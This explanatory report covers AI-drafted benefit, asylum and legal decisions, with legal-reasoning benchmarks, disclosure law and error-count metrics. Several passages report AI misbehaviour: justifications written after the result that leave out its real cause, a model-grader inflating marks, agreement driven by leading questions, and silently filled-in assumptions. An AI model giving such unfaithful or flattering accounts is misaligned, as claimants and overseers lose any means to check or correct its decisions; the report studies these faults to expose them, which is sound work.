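A decision can state the facts correctly, weigh the evidence sensibly, cite only real sources, and still get the law wrong. Anyone can check the reasoning against the law, but a claimant who looks up the rule quoted in her letter will usually find it there word for word and feel reassured. To notice the mistake, she would have to know that a different rule applies, or that courts have given this one a meaning its words don't suggest.

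### Six errors that need no invented source

The examples in the table are invented. In each of them, every source in the letter exists.

| Error | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal test | The officer asks whether the claimant can climb stairs, but the rule asks whether she can do it repeatedly | The exact wording of the rule |
| Reversed burden of proof | The officer expects the claimant to prove that she reported a change, but the department has to prove that she didn't | The rules on proof, which may be in another document |
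| Outdated rule | The letter applies a savings limit that rose in April | The version in force on the right date |
| Missed exception | A residence rule excludes the applicant, but a later paragraph exempts refugees | The rest of the regulation |
| Stretched precedent | The letter penalises a woman who forgot a £40 account, citing a case about a man who hid £40,000 | The facts of the earlier case |
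| Conclusion that doesn't follow | The officer accepts that the claimant can't wash or cook alone, then finds that she needs no help | Only the letter |

A claimant can see from the letter alone that its conclusion contradicts its findings. The other errors can leave the letter internally consistent, so rereading it won't help her find them.

Outdated rules are a problem for language models because an old law and its replacement look much the same. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU laws from 1953 to 2025, in which one law repeals, corrects or extends the other, or makes it obsolete. A model given both texts can still fail to identify which one applies. Medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, but legal models struggled to distinguish useful sources from misleading ones. Most of the models tested were small or from 2025, so current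 ones may do better. Molfetta and colleagues also cite CourtReasoner, a 2025 test by Han and colleagues in which most of the court-style analyses that models wrote contained invalid reasoning or irrelevant citations.

### One letter, read twice

In another invented example, a woman's benefit should have fallen when her son moved out. Six months later she receives this letter:

> You received £1,840 too much between April and September. Under regulation 12, the department may recover an overpayment if the claimant failed to report a change of circumstances. You say you phoned on 6 April to report that your son had moved out. We have no record of this call, and you have not provided evidence of it. You therefore failed to report the change, and we will recover the full amount.

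She looks up regulation 12 and finds that the letter quotes it correctly. She did receive too much money, and she has no proof of the call. She knows the conclusion is false because she made the call, but the letter seems to give a fair reason for not believing her. She may well blame herself for not writing down the operator's name.

A specialist in benefits law would mark the last two sentences like this:

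> We have no record of this call, and **you have not provided evidence of it**. *(She doesn't have to. The department has to prove that she failed to report the change.)* You **therefore** failed to report the change. *(This doesn't follow. So far, nobody has proved anything about the call.)*

The department might still win under the correct rule. If its system logs every incoming call and shows none from her number that day, that is good evidence that she didn't ring. The letter mentions no such check, and an officer who thought the claimant had to prove she rang had no reason to do one.

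The mistake also points the claimant towards the wrong remedy. She will probably search for an old phone bill. If she finds one, the department can cancel the debt because of new evidence, without anyone recording that the letter put the burden of proof on the wrong party. If she doesn't find one, she may give up, even though she never needed one.

### Three judgments in a Polish exam

Experts can also miss such errors on a first reading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had one attempt at writing a judgment in a tender dispute. The models could search legislation and earlier rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on what they knew.

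The official exam committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o, mark them using the same criteria.

| | Use of legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
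| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The judgments looked formally correct and well written, and the committee initially thought they were legally valid, but changed its mind on closer reading. One of the judges said GPT-4.1's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 had confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, built its reasoning around a legal problem that the case didn't raise, and drawn on rulings only loosely connected to the dispute. Claude largely reached the right result, but its reasoning was contradictory.

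GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it gave those marks, but failed to compare the reasoning with it. A department that plans to use a second model to check the legal reasoning in its letters should therefore first test that model on letters with known errors.

GPT-4.1 did far better at clerical work. On a separate set of 101 cases, it extracted details such as dates, fees and deadlines with about 98 per cent accuracy. A party can easily check these details, but most parties can't check the legal reasoning, where the model was unreliable. A party who finds the dates and fee correct has some reason to trust the rest of the judgment, but in this case that trust would be misplaced.

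This evidence is limited. The exam had only one case, and the committee knew that the judgments came from AI, although its members said the judgments were so much worse than the human candidates' work that knowing this made no difference. The judgments cited some provisions that did not exist, so the marks partly reflect invented authorities. The committee described its first impression to the researchers, who did not measure it.

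### Recognising a wrong account of a judgment

An official who uses a model to check a draft needs it to detect legal errors in someone else's text. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests this with 1,414 true-or-false questions about Korean court cases. Three lawyers reviewed the answers. The models receive a judgment, a complaint or a statement of facts and mark a supplied claim about it as true or false, without drafting anything themselves.

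In one of the cases, South Korea's Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. The court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One false summary said that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court, and reduced mental capacity to a fixed IQ score. A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, accepted this summary. But it also answered yes to every other question in the test, so its answer can't be used to judge how convincing the summary was.

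GPT-4o made a subtler mistake on the same case. It accepted a summary that argued for treating the contract as voidable (valid until someone cancels it) rather than void. A lawyer might make that argument, but the court had decided otherwise, and a summary should report the court's decision.

*TriBench-Ko* uses an F1 score that combines how well a model handles true and false statements. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that always answers yes scores about 0.33. The test included both GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much newer GPT-5.4, so readers can see what has improved.

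| What was wrong with the false statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 0.843 | 0.933 |
| A misapplied statute | 0.673 | 0.822 |
| A summary that rules on the case itself | 0.664 | 0.877 |
| Missing legal material | 0.487 | 0.533 |

The newer model is much better at detecting misapplied statutes, though it still detects them less well than invented material. It is barely better at detecting missing legal material, which would include a missed exception.

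The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Some test questions began with a leading remark, such as a suggestion that the lower court's ruling was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 scored 0.830 on this part of the test, and all 13 models averaged 0.645. If an official has already decided to refuse and asks a tool to confirm that the refusal is lawful, the tool may agree partly because of how she asked.

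### Wrong rules and wrong answers in German exams

The most recent of the three studies, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), is much broader. It tested 12 models on 581 published German exam cases, 15 new ones, and 531 short yes-or-no questions. German law students learn to solve a case in four steps: state the rule, define its elements, match the facts to each element, and conclude. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the answers against experts' solutions.

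| Share of answers | Leading commercial models | Cheaper commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues from the wrong rules (published cases) | 3.3% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Long but shallow (published cases) | 20.2% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Wrong yes-or-no answer (short questions) | 19.1% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

A public body may prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they let it keep its files on its own computers. These models chose the wrong rules more than three times as often as the leading commercial models. Such an answer follows the four steps properly but starts from the wrong rules, so a claimant who checked each step could find them all in order.

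The leading models had a different typical fault. A fifth of their answers to the published cases exceeded 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for matching the facts to the rule and for handling the difficult points. A claimant could easily mistake that length for thoroughness.

The answer to about half of the short questions is yes, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. The leading models did much better but still got nearly one in five wrong. They had no legal database to search, so an office tool that has one might make fewer mistakes.

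These results suggest that the problem has shrunk since the Polish exam. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 76 and 83 per cent of the published cases and at least 93 per cent of the new ones. The exams are too different for a direct comparison, and the models may have seen some of the published cases in training. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer of these errors. Routine casework is probably easier than exam questions, but if it were as hard, even an error rate of 3.3 per cent would mean 3,300 letters with the wrong rule in every 100,000.

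Automatic marking seems to have improved too. GPT-4o gave the Polish judgments between 51 and 77 points more than the committee did. In the German study, three human graders marked 15 of the models' solutions without knowing who had written them, and GPT-5.4-mini's marks averaged within a point of theirs, though on individual solutions they differed from the graders' average by about 13 points out of 100. Accuracy also varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the same solutions about 18 points too high.

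### How lay readers judge AI legal text

People without legal training seem to respond well to legal text from a language model. In two experiments described in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of the legal advice they read were more willing to act on a model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The model's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170 for the lawyers'. One explanation the paper offers is that participants mistook complex language for good advice.

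A third experiment found that people could tell the two kinds of advice apart. But someone who recognises a model's style in a decision letter still can't tell from that whether any sentence is wrong, or which one. The woman with the overpayment might guess correctly that software wrote her letter and complain about that. The department could reply that an officer had approved it, and the letter would still put the burden of proof on the wrong party.

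The experiments measured willingness to act on advice, not the ability to find mistakes in a decision. A refused claimant may be harder to persuade than someone who asks for advice and hopes to use it, because she has a motive to doubt what she reads. But the members of the Polish committee were specialists who knew they were reading AI text, and the judgments still impressed them at first. A claimant with no legal training is unlikely to do better just because she is unhappy with the decision.

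### Reasons that did not produce the result

A claimant can only challenge the reasons given in her decision letter. If something else produced the decision, she may refute them all and then receive the same decision with new reasons.

Legal reasoning can read well and be wrong because the model wrote the result before the reasons. German lawyers distinguish the style of exam answers, where the conclusion follows the reasoning, from that of court judgments, where the result comes first. Decision letters often put the result first too. A judge who writes this way has normally worked out the case beforehand. If a language model starts with a refusal without first working through the case, its reasons are just a plausible continuation of that refusal. An official can produce the same effect by deciding to refuse and then asking the tool for reasons.

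A careful claimant could notice an error when a letter's reasons support a different result from the one it gives. On the short German questions, Nagl and colleagues found 222 answers (out of 6,365) in which the reasoning was sound but the yes or no was wrong. Among the leading models, these made up nearly a quarter of all wrong answers.

Such mismatches almost disappeared in the long answers. Of 6,959 solutions to the published cases, only 16 combined sound reasoning with a wrong outcome, and 18 combined weak reasoning with a correct one. The models may have reasoned their way to the result more carefully when they wrote at length, or they may have been better at making the reasons fit it. Neither explanation can be ruled out from the marks, because the grader saw only the finished text.

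A convincing set of reasons may not explain the result. The conflicting answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests showed that a model can write good reasons for either side, so those reasons don't explain why it chose one. *The Silent Judge* also identifies a cause of the models' results, the date label, that their justifications left out. Neither study used real decision letters, so how often this happens in casework is unknown.

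An institution could test its drafts by changing the fact that supposedly decided the case. Suppose a letter refuses an applicant because her tenancy agreement is missing. The institution adds a valid agreement to a copy of the file and runs the tool again. If the new draft grants the application, the missing agreement probably mattered. If it refuses again on another ground, either there were two good reasons to refuse and the first letter gave only one, or the missing agreement was never the real reason. A reviewer would have to read the file to find out which.

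The applicant can run this test only slowly, by sending the agreement and waiting for a new decision. If she receives a second refusal that never mentions tenancy, she may suspect that the first reason was a pretext, but she can't rule out that the officer noticed something else.

Having a model reason before it answers does not solve the problem. Nagl and colleagues compared two versions of the same open-weight model, and the one that reasons first had an average mark only about four points higher out of 100.

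### Whether officials reason any better

An institution can fairly reply that its officials have always misread rules, copied old paragraphs and found reasons for decisions they had already made. Some of the evidence favours the software over the officials.

In the German study, people also solved the 15 new cases, with a two-hour limit for each. Most were law students, and a few were trainees, graduates or people without legal training. Those who worked without AI could use statutes, legal databases and the internet, and 52 per cent of their solutions passed. When participants could also use any language model, 88 per cent of their solutions passed. The difference also held among the 23 people who worked under both conditions. If a benefits office gives its caseworkers little legal training, a good model may well improve the legal reasoning in their letters.

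But the participants had to solve the case and submit their own answer, which takes more thought than approving a finished draft. They were also mostly students. The human candidates in the Polish exam had at least five years' experience in the field, and the committee thought their judgments were much better than the models'. That comparison used older models, so neither study shows how a current model compares with an experienced official.

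Legal experts also disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Nagl and colleagues cite a German experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. One lawyer may therefore defend reasoning that another calls an error. Lawyers are much less likely to disagree that applying a repealed rule or reversing the burden of proof is an error.

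Human and AI errors may also follow different patterns, even if they are equally common. When one officer misreads a rule, her colleagues often read it correctly, and an adviser who sees both her letters and theirs may notice the difference. If a drafting tool misreads the rule, every letter can contain the same mistake, so an adviser who compares them will see no difference. The institution can fix all future letters by correcting the tool once, but only if it finds out that the tool got the law wrong. If it cancels the woman's £1,840 debt because she found her phone bill, it will not discover the legal error.

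## What disclosure, advisers and AI tools let a party see

The woman with the £1,840 debt could have found the error in her letter if somebody had told her about the rule on proof, which is public. The asylum seeker whose interview summary omitted a police visit needed to see that summary. Institutions can supply some of the material that parties need to compare with a decision, and advisers can supply some of the rest. AI tools can now do part of the comparison.

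### What each kind of disclosure adds

The simplest disclosure is a notice that a language model worked on the case, but it gives the party nothing to compare the decision with. Adé's letter had one, and she would have spotted the control panels without it. A notice mainly helps people know what to ask for. An asylum seeker who knows that a summary exists can request it, and her lawyer can ask whether the officer also read the transcript. If every letter carries the same notice, though, it can't help anyone identify which letters are wrong.

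Access to the case file lets a party compare the decision with the record to find missing facts. A claimant can check whether the social worker's report reached the department and whether the transcript includes her answer about the police visit, but she still won't know which of those papers the officer read.

Letting the claimant see and correct the AI summary before the decision deals with that more directly. If the summary omits a fact she supplied, such as the police visit, the officer can put it back before anyone needs an appeal. But the summary won't alert her to reports or legal options she doesn't know about, and she would rarely notice a problem of emphasis, such as the toned-down diagnoses in Rickman's experiment.

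A link from each finding to the page it came from lets a reader check for invented or misread evidence in seconds, if she also has the file. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned from three barristers, suggests replacing the summary with an index. The software would list, for example, paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of the transcript as dealing with torture, and the official would read them. An index can still miss a relevant paragraph, but it can't attribute to the claimant something she didn't say.

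To detect a missing option, a party needs a different document, a letter that lists every option the rules allow and gives a reason for rejecting each one. In the earlier example, a claimant lost 13 weeks of benefit because the draft didn't mention that the rules allowed a warning. She would have learned about the warning from such a letter. The institution would need to take the list from the rules, because a model that writes a new list for each case can leave out the warning again. A model can also produce a plausible reason for rejecting an option that nobody considered, but the claimant could still dispute that reason.

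Saved drafts and prompts can show how an error got into a decision. They would probably have settled whether software made up Adé's duties or somebody picked the wrong occupation code. If an officer prompted the software for a refusal before anyone had assessed the evidence, the claimant would have good grounds to argue that the officer chose the result before the reasons. An expert could also use the prompt to rerun the case with the evidence in a different order, though few claimants could do this themselves.

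A California law in force since January 2026 (Senate Bill 524) requires police departments to keep the first AI-written draft of a report for as long as they keep the final report. They must also record who used the software and which recordings it worked from. A police report isn't a decision, but prosecutors and courts rely on it, and a defence lawyer could use the draft to see what the officer changed. She would first have to obtain the draft, because the duty to keep it doesn't require the department to hand it over.

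The table shows what each disclosure would let a careful claimant find.

| Disclosure | False content | Omission | Misweighting | Wrong legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | Only a reason to look | Only a reason to look | No | No |
| Case file | Yes | Missing facts | No | Rarely |
| AI summary before the decision | Yes | Facts she supplied | Rarely | No |
| Links from findings to sources | Yes | Sometimes | No | Misused sources |
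| List of options | No | Missing options | No | Some missed exceptions |
| Drafts and prompts | Yes | Facts that an earlier draft included | With an expert's help | Sometimes |

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The misweighting column is almost empty because none of these disclosures covers other people's cases. In an Austrian dispute, a court's expert proposed disclosing such cases. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had given her a poor automated score. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the company's information suggested that she was creditworthy, the opposite of the actual result. The expert thought she should receive her data, the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let her check these,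 he also wanted her to receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The court didn't think a formula or an account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

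An explanation of that kind could expose misweighting. The woman with arthritis in the earlier example was refused because of a wrong month. If she learned that she would have received the benefit had both dates been given as May, she would know that an error about her job had outweighed her consultant's report. If a language model drafted the decision, the institution would have to correct the date and rerun the case several times to find this out, because the model's own account of what mattered may be wrong.

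Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They can't decide that for themselves, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and may keep the formula from the customer.

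Most recipients of AI-drafted decisions will struggle to use this right, because it covers only decisions that software takes alone, and an official has approved theirs. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), may help them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court treated a credit score as an automated decision where the business that received it "draws strongly" on it. A refused applicant could argue that an officer who read only the summary of her interview drew strongly on it. This would be harder to argue than in *SCHUFA*, because a credit score nearly decides the outcome and an interview summary usually doesn't. She would also need evidence of what the officer had read.

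The GDPR's ordinary right of access lets people obtain the personal data an institution holds about them and have mistakes corrected, whether or not automation was involved. The judges in the Austrian case said the customer could use it to get the credit profile the company had generated, so it should also cover the facts in an AI summary. It may not cover the legal reasoning. In *YS and Others* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, the same court held that the legal analysis in an official's internal note was not itself personal data. An applicant might therefore be able to obtain a summary that left out a fact, but not a paragraph that misread the law.

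### Article 86 and the 2026 delay

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fits AI-drafted decisions better, because it applies when an institution bases a decision on an AI system's output, even if a person made the decision. Someone who is significantly affected by the decision and thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could show her that a summary existed, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a copy.

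The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum and visa applications or decide who gets public benefits, and systems that help judges research facts and law. However, the Act doesn't class some of these systems as high-risk if they only do preparatory work for a human assessment, and the supplier of a summarising tool may well argue that its product meets this condition.

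It is unclear whether people can use Article 86's right to an explanation yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing. If the final law kept the proposal's scope, Article 86 has applied since that date.

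An institution could reply that the right to an explanation doesn't yet apply to any system. The article that defines high-risk systems is in Chapter III, Section 1, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules. Until then, a claimant can ask for an explanation but can't count on getting one.

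Article 26(11) requires institutions to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but it has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. During that period, people may have a right to ask what part AI played in a decision, while the institution has no duty under the Act to tell them it used AI.

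Johari (2026) argues that the ban on returning refugees to danger already imposes procedural requirements on any asylum authority that uses AI to build the factual record, and that postponing the AI Act doesn't suspend them.

### The British legal opinion

The Open Rights Group opinion argues that, under the UK GDPR and the common law, asylum seekers should see the summaries of their interviews.

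The common law argument is about fairness. A mistake could send someone back to torture, so the barristers conclude that claimants have a right to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and to receive the output. They think the argument is strongest for interview summaries, because the claimant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. They call the current practice of not telling claimants "likely to be unlawful".

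The barristers base their data protection argument on the duties to keep personal data accurate, to be open about its use, and to let people see and correct it. They argue that the department breaches these duties if a summary is inaccurate or if the claimant is prevented from checking it. British law has an exemption for immigration control, but only where disclosure would be likely to prejudice that control. The barristers could not foresee how the exemption would apply here.

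The Home Office says it does not tell claimants because the summary is an additional aid and the official must still review the full transcript. This is a fair reply to part of the opinion, which accepts that no problem of relevance arises if the official properly considers all the source material. It is a weaker reply to the data protection argument, because a false statement in a summary is inaccurate personal data even if the official later reads the correct version.

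The barristers signed the opinion in February 2026, two months before the tool went into general use. They were advising a group that wants the tool withdrawn, and a judge might disagree with them. A judge might also give more weight than they did to the department's rule on reading transcripts. The barristers say they could find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the source material, but their opinion quotes the department's statement that the official must review the full transcript.

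The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions, is unlikely to help these claimants much. It gives people information about a significant decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result, but only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". An institution whose officials approve every draft will say they are meaningfully involved. To show otherwise, a claimant would need to know how long the official spent on the case and which documents she opened, and the institution holds the logs that record this. The Act also limits access requests to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find.

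### What disclosure costs the institution

The Home Office says it is withholding the prompt for its summarising tool because of cyber security and possible abuse of the system. The barristers found this hard to understand. People might shape their evidence to suit a published prompt, though that risk seems small when the tool is summarising answers to an interviewer's questions. The department also refused to say whether it would add its tools to the government's public register of algorithms, saying that answering that and several other questions would be too onerous. It has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group.

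Staff time is probably a stronger objection to disclosure than secrecy. In the Home Office's pilot, the summaries saved about 23 minutes per transcript review. If the department sent every claimant their summary, three in ten asked for a correction, and each request took 40 minutes, the requests would take an average of 12 minutes a case, just over half the time saved. Many claimants would also need an interpreter. But a correction before the decision might prevent an appeal that takes days.

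Files often contain other people's information, such as an ex-husband's address or the name of an informant, which someone has to remove before disclosure. Officials may stop writing down their doubts if they know the claimant will see their drafts and notes. A list of rejected options gives an unhappy claimant more to dispute, even when the official chose correctly. These drawbacks are easiest to accept when a disclosure exposes errors that nothing else would, as disclosing the summary of an asylum interview does.

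### What a lawyer adds

A good lawyer can check the decision against the law, and often against the file as well, because she knows how to ask for it. But in about three quarters of civil cases in US state courts, at least one party has no lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026).

People with lawyers generally do better, but lawyers also choose their cases. Suppose strong appeals succeed 70 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent, with or without a lawyer. If 80 per cent of the appeals that lawyers take are strong, they will win 60 per cent of their cases. If only 20 per cent of the remaining appeals are strong, people without lawyers will win 30 per cent of theirs. People with lawyers would then win twice as often, even though having a lawyer made no difference to any appeal.

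Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who is offered a lawyer. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Seron, Frankel, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports one such experiment. Of the tenants who had lawyers, 22 per cent had judgments against them, compared with 51 per cent of those without. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a similar experiment with people claiming unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. An offer of help from a Harvard student clinic had no statistically significant effect on whether they won, and it delayed their cases. The value of a lawyer evidently depends on the type of case, perhaps partly on how much the judge helps people who come without one.

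Neither experiment tested whether lawyers find more errors. A 2022 study by Toy-Cronin and colleagues, which Lou and Shin describe, comes a little closer. Lay people and lawyers drafted claims for a mock online court, and retired judges rated the claims without knowing who had written them. The lay claims were worse overall, though there were exceptions in both groups. Lay drafters were less effective at reporting the relevant details, and sometimes included them without making clear why they mattered. Everyone worked from the same facts, so differences in the strength of the cases can't explain this result.

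A lawyer can't check a summary against the file if she doesn't know the summary exists. Similarly, the Albanian man's solicitors couldn't look up a deadline that hadn't been published.

### Organisations that handle many cases

A law centre or claimants' charity can notice when the same error recurs across its clients' cases. Suppose a law centre takes on 60 refused claimants a year. In the year before the benefits office starts using a summarising tool, 6 of the 60 refusals overlook a document the client had sent. The next year, 15 do. Each client knows only about their own overlooked document and may think it was bad luck. The centre has reason to suspect the tool, because chance would rarely produce such a large increase.

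The centre should still be careful, because its clients are not a random sample. If it had meanwhile published advice about missing documents, more people with that problem would probably have come to it.

Organisations can detect misweighting only by working together. In the earlier example of a department that gave too much importance to small date errors, detecting the problem took nearly 400 claims with a date error and nearly 400 without. Ten organisations with 40 of each could just about reach those numbers by pooling their claims. The comparison needs both refused and granted claims. Organisations that help people apply see both, but those that only handle appeals mostly see refusals.

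An organisation also has more reason than a single client to insist that the department admit the legal error. The woman with the overpayment only needs her debt cancelled, but a charity with 30 similar letters will want the admission because otherwise the next 30 clients will get the same paragraph.

Some information is available only at this level. Open Rights Group investigated the asylum tools using eleven written questions and two letters from MPs, and six responses to freedom of information requests. No claimant could have learned from her own file that specialists had failed 45 of 203 summaries. The group has also changed the law on access. It joined the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, in challenging an earlier version of the immigration exemption in court, and the government then amended the exemption.

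Campaigning organisations have their own reasons for raising alarms. Cameron and Gordon find that activists who accuse politicians show many of the same biases as the benefit claimants in Prendergast's model. A charity for refused applicants, for example, is unlikely to report that a tool grants too many claims.

### Asking a chatbot to check the letter

A claimant who can't find a lawyer can paste her decision letter into a chatbot. A good chatbot can redo the arithmetic, point out that a conclusion contradicts the findings, and search for a cited document. It can also compare an AI summary with her own account by listing the facts first and checking each one, though this method missed most omissions in tests. It can't compare the letter with a file she hasn't obtained or with other people's cases.

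What she learns also depends on what she asks. Suppose the woman with the overpayment asks how she can prove that she phoned the department on 6 April. A helpful answer would suggest getting an itemised bill from her phone company, but that would not address the legal error. If she pasted in the whole letter and asked whether the department had applied regulation 12 correctly, she would have a better chance of finding out who has to prove what. But she already believes from the letter that she has to prove the call, so she has no reason to ask.

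Lou and Shin distinguish legal reasoning from "lawyering", which includes turning a client's messy story into a clear legal question. They argue that tests of legal AI start after a lawyer has done this work, and so overstate how much the models would help someone without a lawyer. They worry most that a model will accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build its answer on it. They think this is likely but did not test it.

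They ran a simpler test, giving three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, first in clean form and then with a typing error every two to four words or surrounded by irrelevant descriptions of scenery. Accuracy generally fell. The test is weak evidence about a claimant using a current chatbot, because much stronger models now exist and few people make that many typing errors. A real claimant's irrelevant details would also be harder to ignore than scenery, since they would be about her case.

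A fact the claimant leaves out may cause more trouble than a spelling mistake. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete instructions filled in the missing details without saying so 41.1 per cent of the time. A woman who doesn't know that carers are exempt from a sanction won't mention that she looks after her mother. If the chatbot assumes she has no caring duties, it will tell her the sanction was correct, and she will be less likely to challenge it than before she asked.

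Chatbots can also produce too many challenges. Someone who asks a chatbot for grounds of appeal will usually get some, whether or not the decision was wrong. Lou and Shin report that people without lawyers already send courts filings containing invented cases and confident misstatements of law. An official then has to spend time looking up cases that don't exist.

The earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, shows how this could backfire. In that example, 60 wrongly refused applicants and 90 correctly refused applicants complained. Suppose chatbots raise these numbers to 90 and 500. Reviewers then have 590 complaints to read instead of 150, so with the same staff, each complaint gets about a quarter of the time. If the time pressure causes reviewers to uphold only 50 per cent of justified complaints instead of 80 per cent, the number of corrected decisions falls from 48 to 45,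 even though 30 more wrongly refused applicants complained.

The institution could hire more reviewers, but the form of a complaint also affects how quickly they can check it. Cameron and Gordon find that voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's accusations against a politician, provided they can verify them with almost no effort. A reviewer can verify a complaint in a minute if it quotes one sentence from the letter and attaches the page that contradicts it. If the same sentence is buried in eight pages of generated grounds, checking them could take her all morning.

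## What the number of caught errors measures

An institution that wants to know whether its drafting software works well usually has one figure to hand, the number of errors on record. This caught-error count adds up the kinds of error. Each kind contributes the number of errors made, multiplied by its catch probability:

caught-error count = (checkable errors × their catch probability) + (hidden errors × their catch probability)

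In an invented example, a benefits office makes 400 checkable and 600 hidden errors a year when people draft its decisions. It then adopts a language model with a citation checker. Checkable errors fall to 100 a year, but the summaries leave out more, so hidden errors rise to 1,200. The probability of catching an error stays at 20 per cent for checkable errors and 1 per cent for hidden ones. The last row of the table shows a better tool that reduces both kinds of error.

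| | Checkable errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Caught-error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafting | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 80 + 6 = 86 |
| AI drafting, more hidden errors | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| AI drafting, fewer hidden errors | 145 | 300 | 445 | 29 + 3 = 32 |

The count falls by 63 per cent with either tool, but the office makes 30 per cent more errors with the first and improves with the second. A manager who sees 32 recorded errors can't tell which tool she bought.

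When hidden errors double from 600 to 1,200, the count of recorded errors rises by only six. A count of about 86 varies by about nine from year to year by chance, so the rise in hidden errors is hard to detect.

### When the count can be trusted

The count equals the total number of errors multiplied by their average catch probability. That average fell from 8.6 per cent under human drafting to 2.5 per cent with the first tool, because most of the remaining errors were hidden. The count therefore tracks quality only while the mix of errors and the catch probability of each kind stay the same. If they do, an office that halves its errors will also halve its count.

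A new drafting tool is likely to change the mix of errors. Software can look up a citation much more easily than it can detect an omission, so the errors it removes first tend to be the ones claimants would have caught. Catch probabilities also change for reasons unrelated to drafting. Suppose the office with human drafting starts sending claimants their files, and the catch probability of hidden errors rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Its count of caught errors rises from 86 to 110, which makes the office look worse although it has made no more errors than before.

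The count is also a poor guide to where managers should spend money. In the example, preventing one checkable error lowers the expected count as much as preventing 20 hidden ones. An office that picks its software by the number of complaints will favour tools that fix citation errors, even if a tool that reads files better would help more people.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

The overturn rate, which many institutions report, has similar problems. It is the share of challenged decisions that change in the party's favour. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for some care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully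 or partly denied 4.1 million. Only 11.5 per cent of the denials were appealed, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those.

That comes to about 380,000 overturned denials, which look very different depending on the denominator:

| Overturned denials as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Appealed denials | 80.7% |
| All denials | 9.3% |
| All requests | 0.7% |

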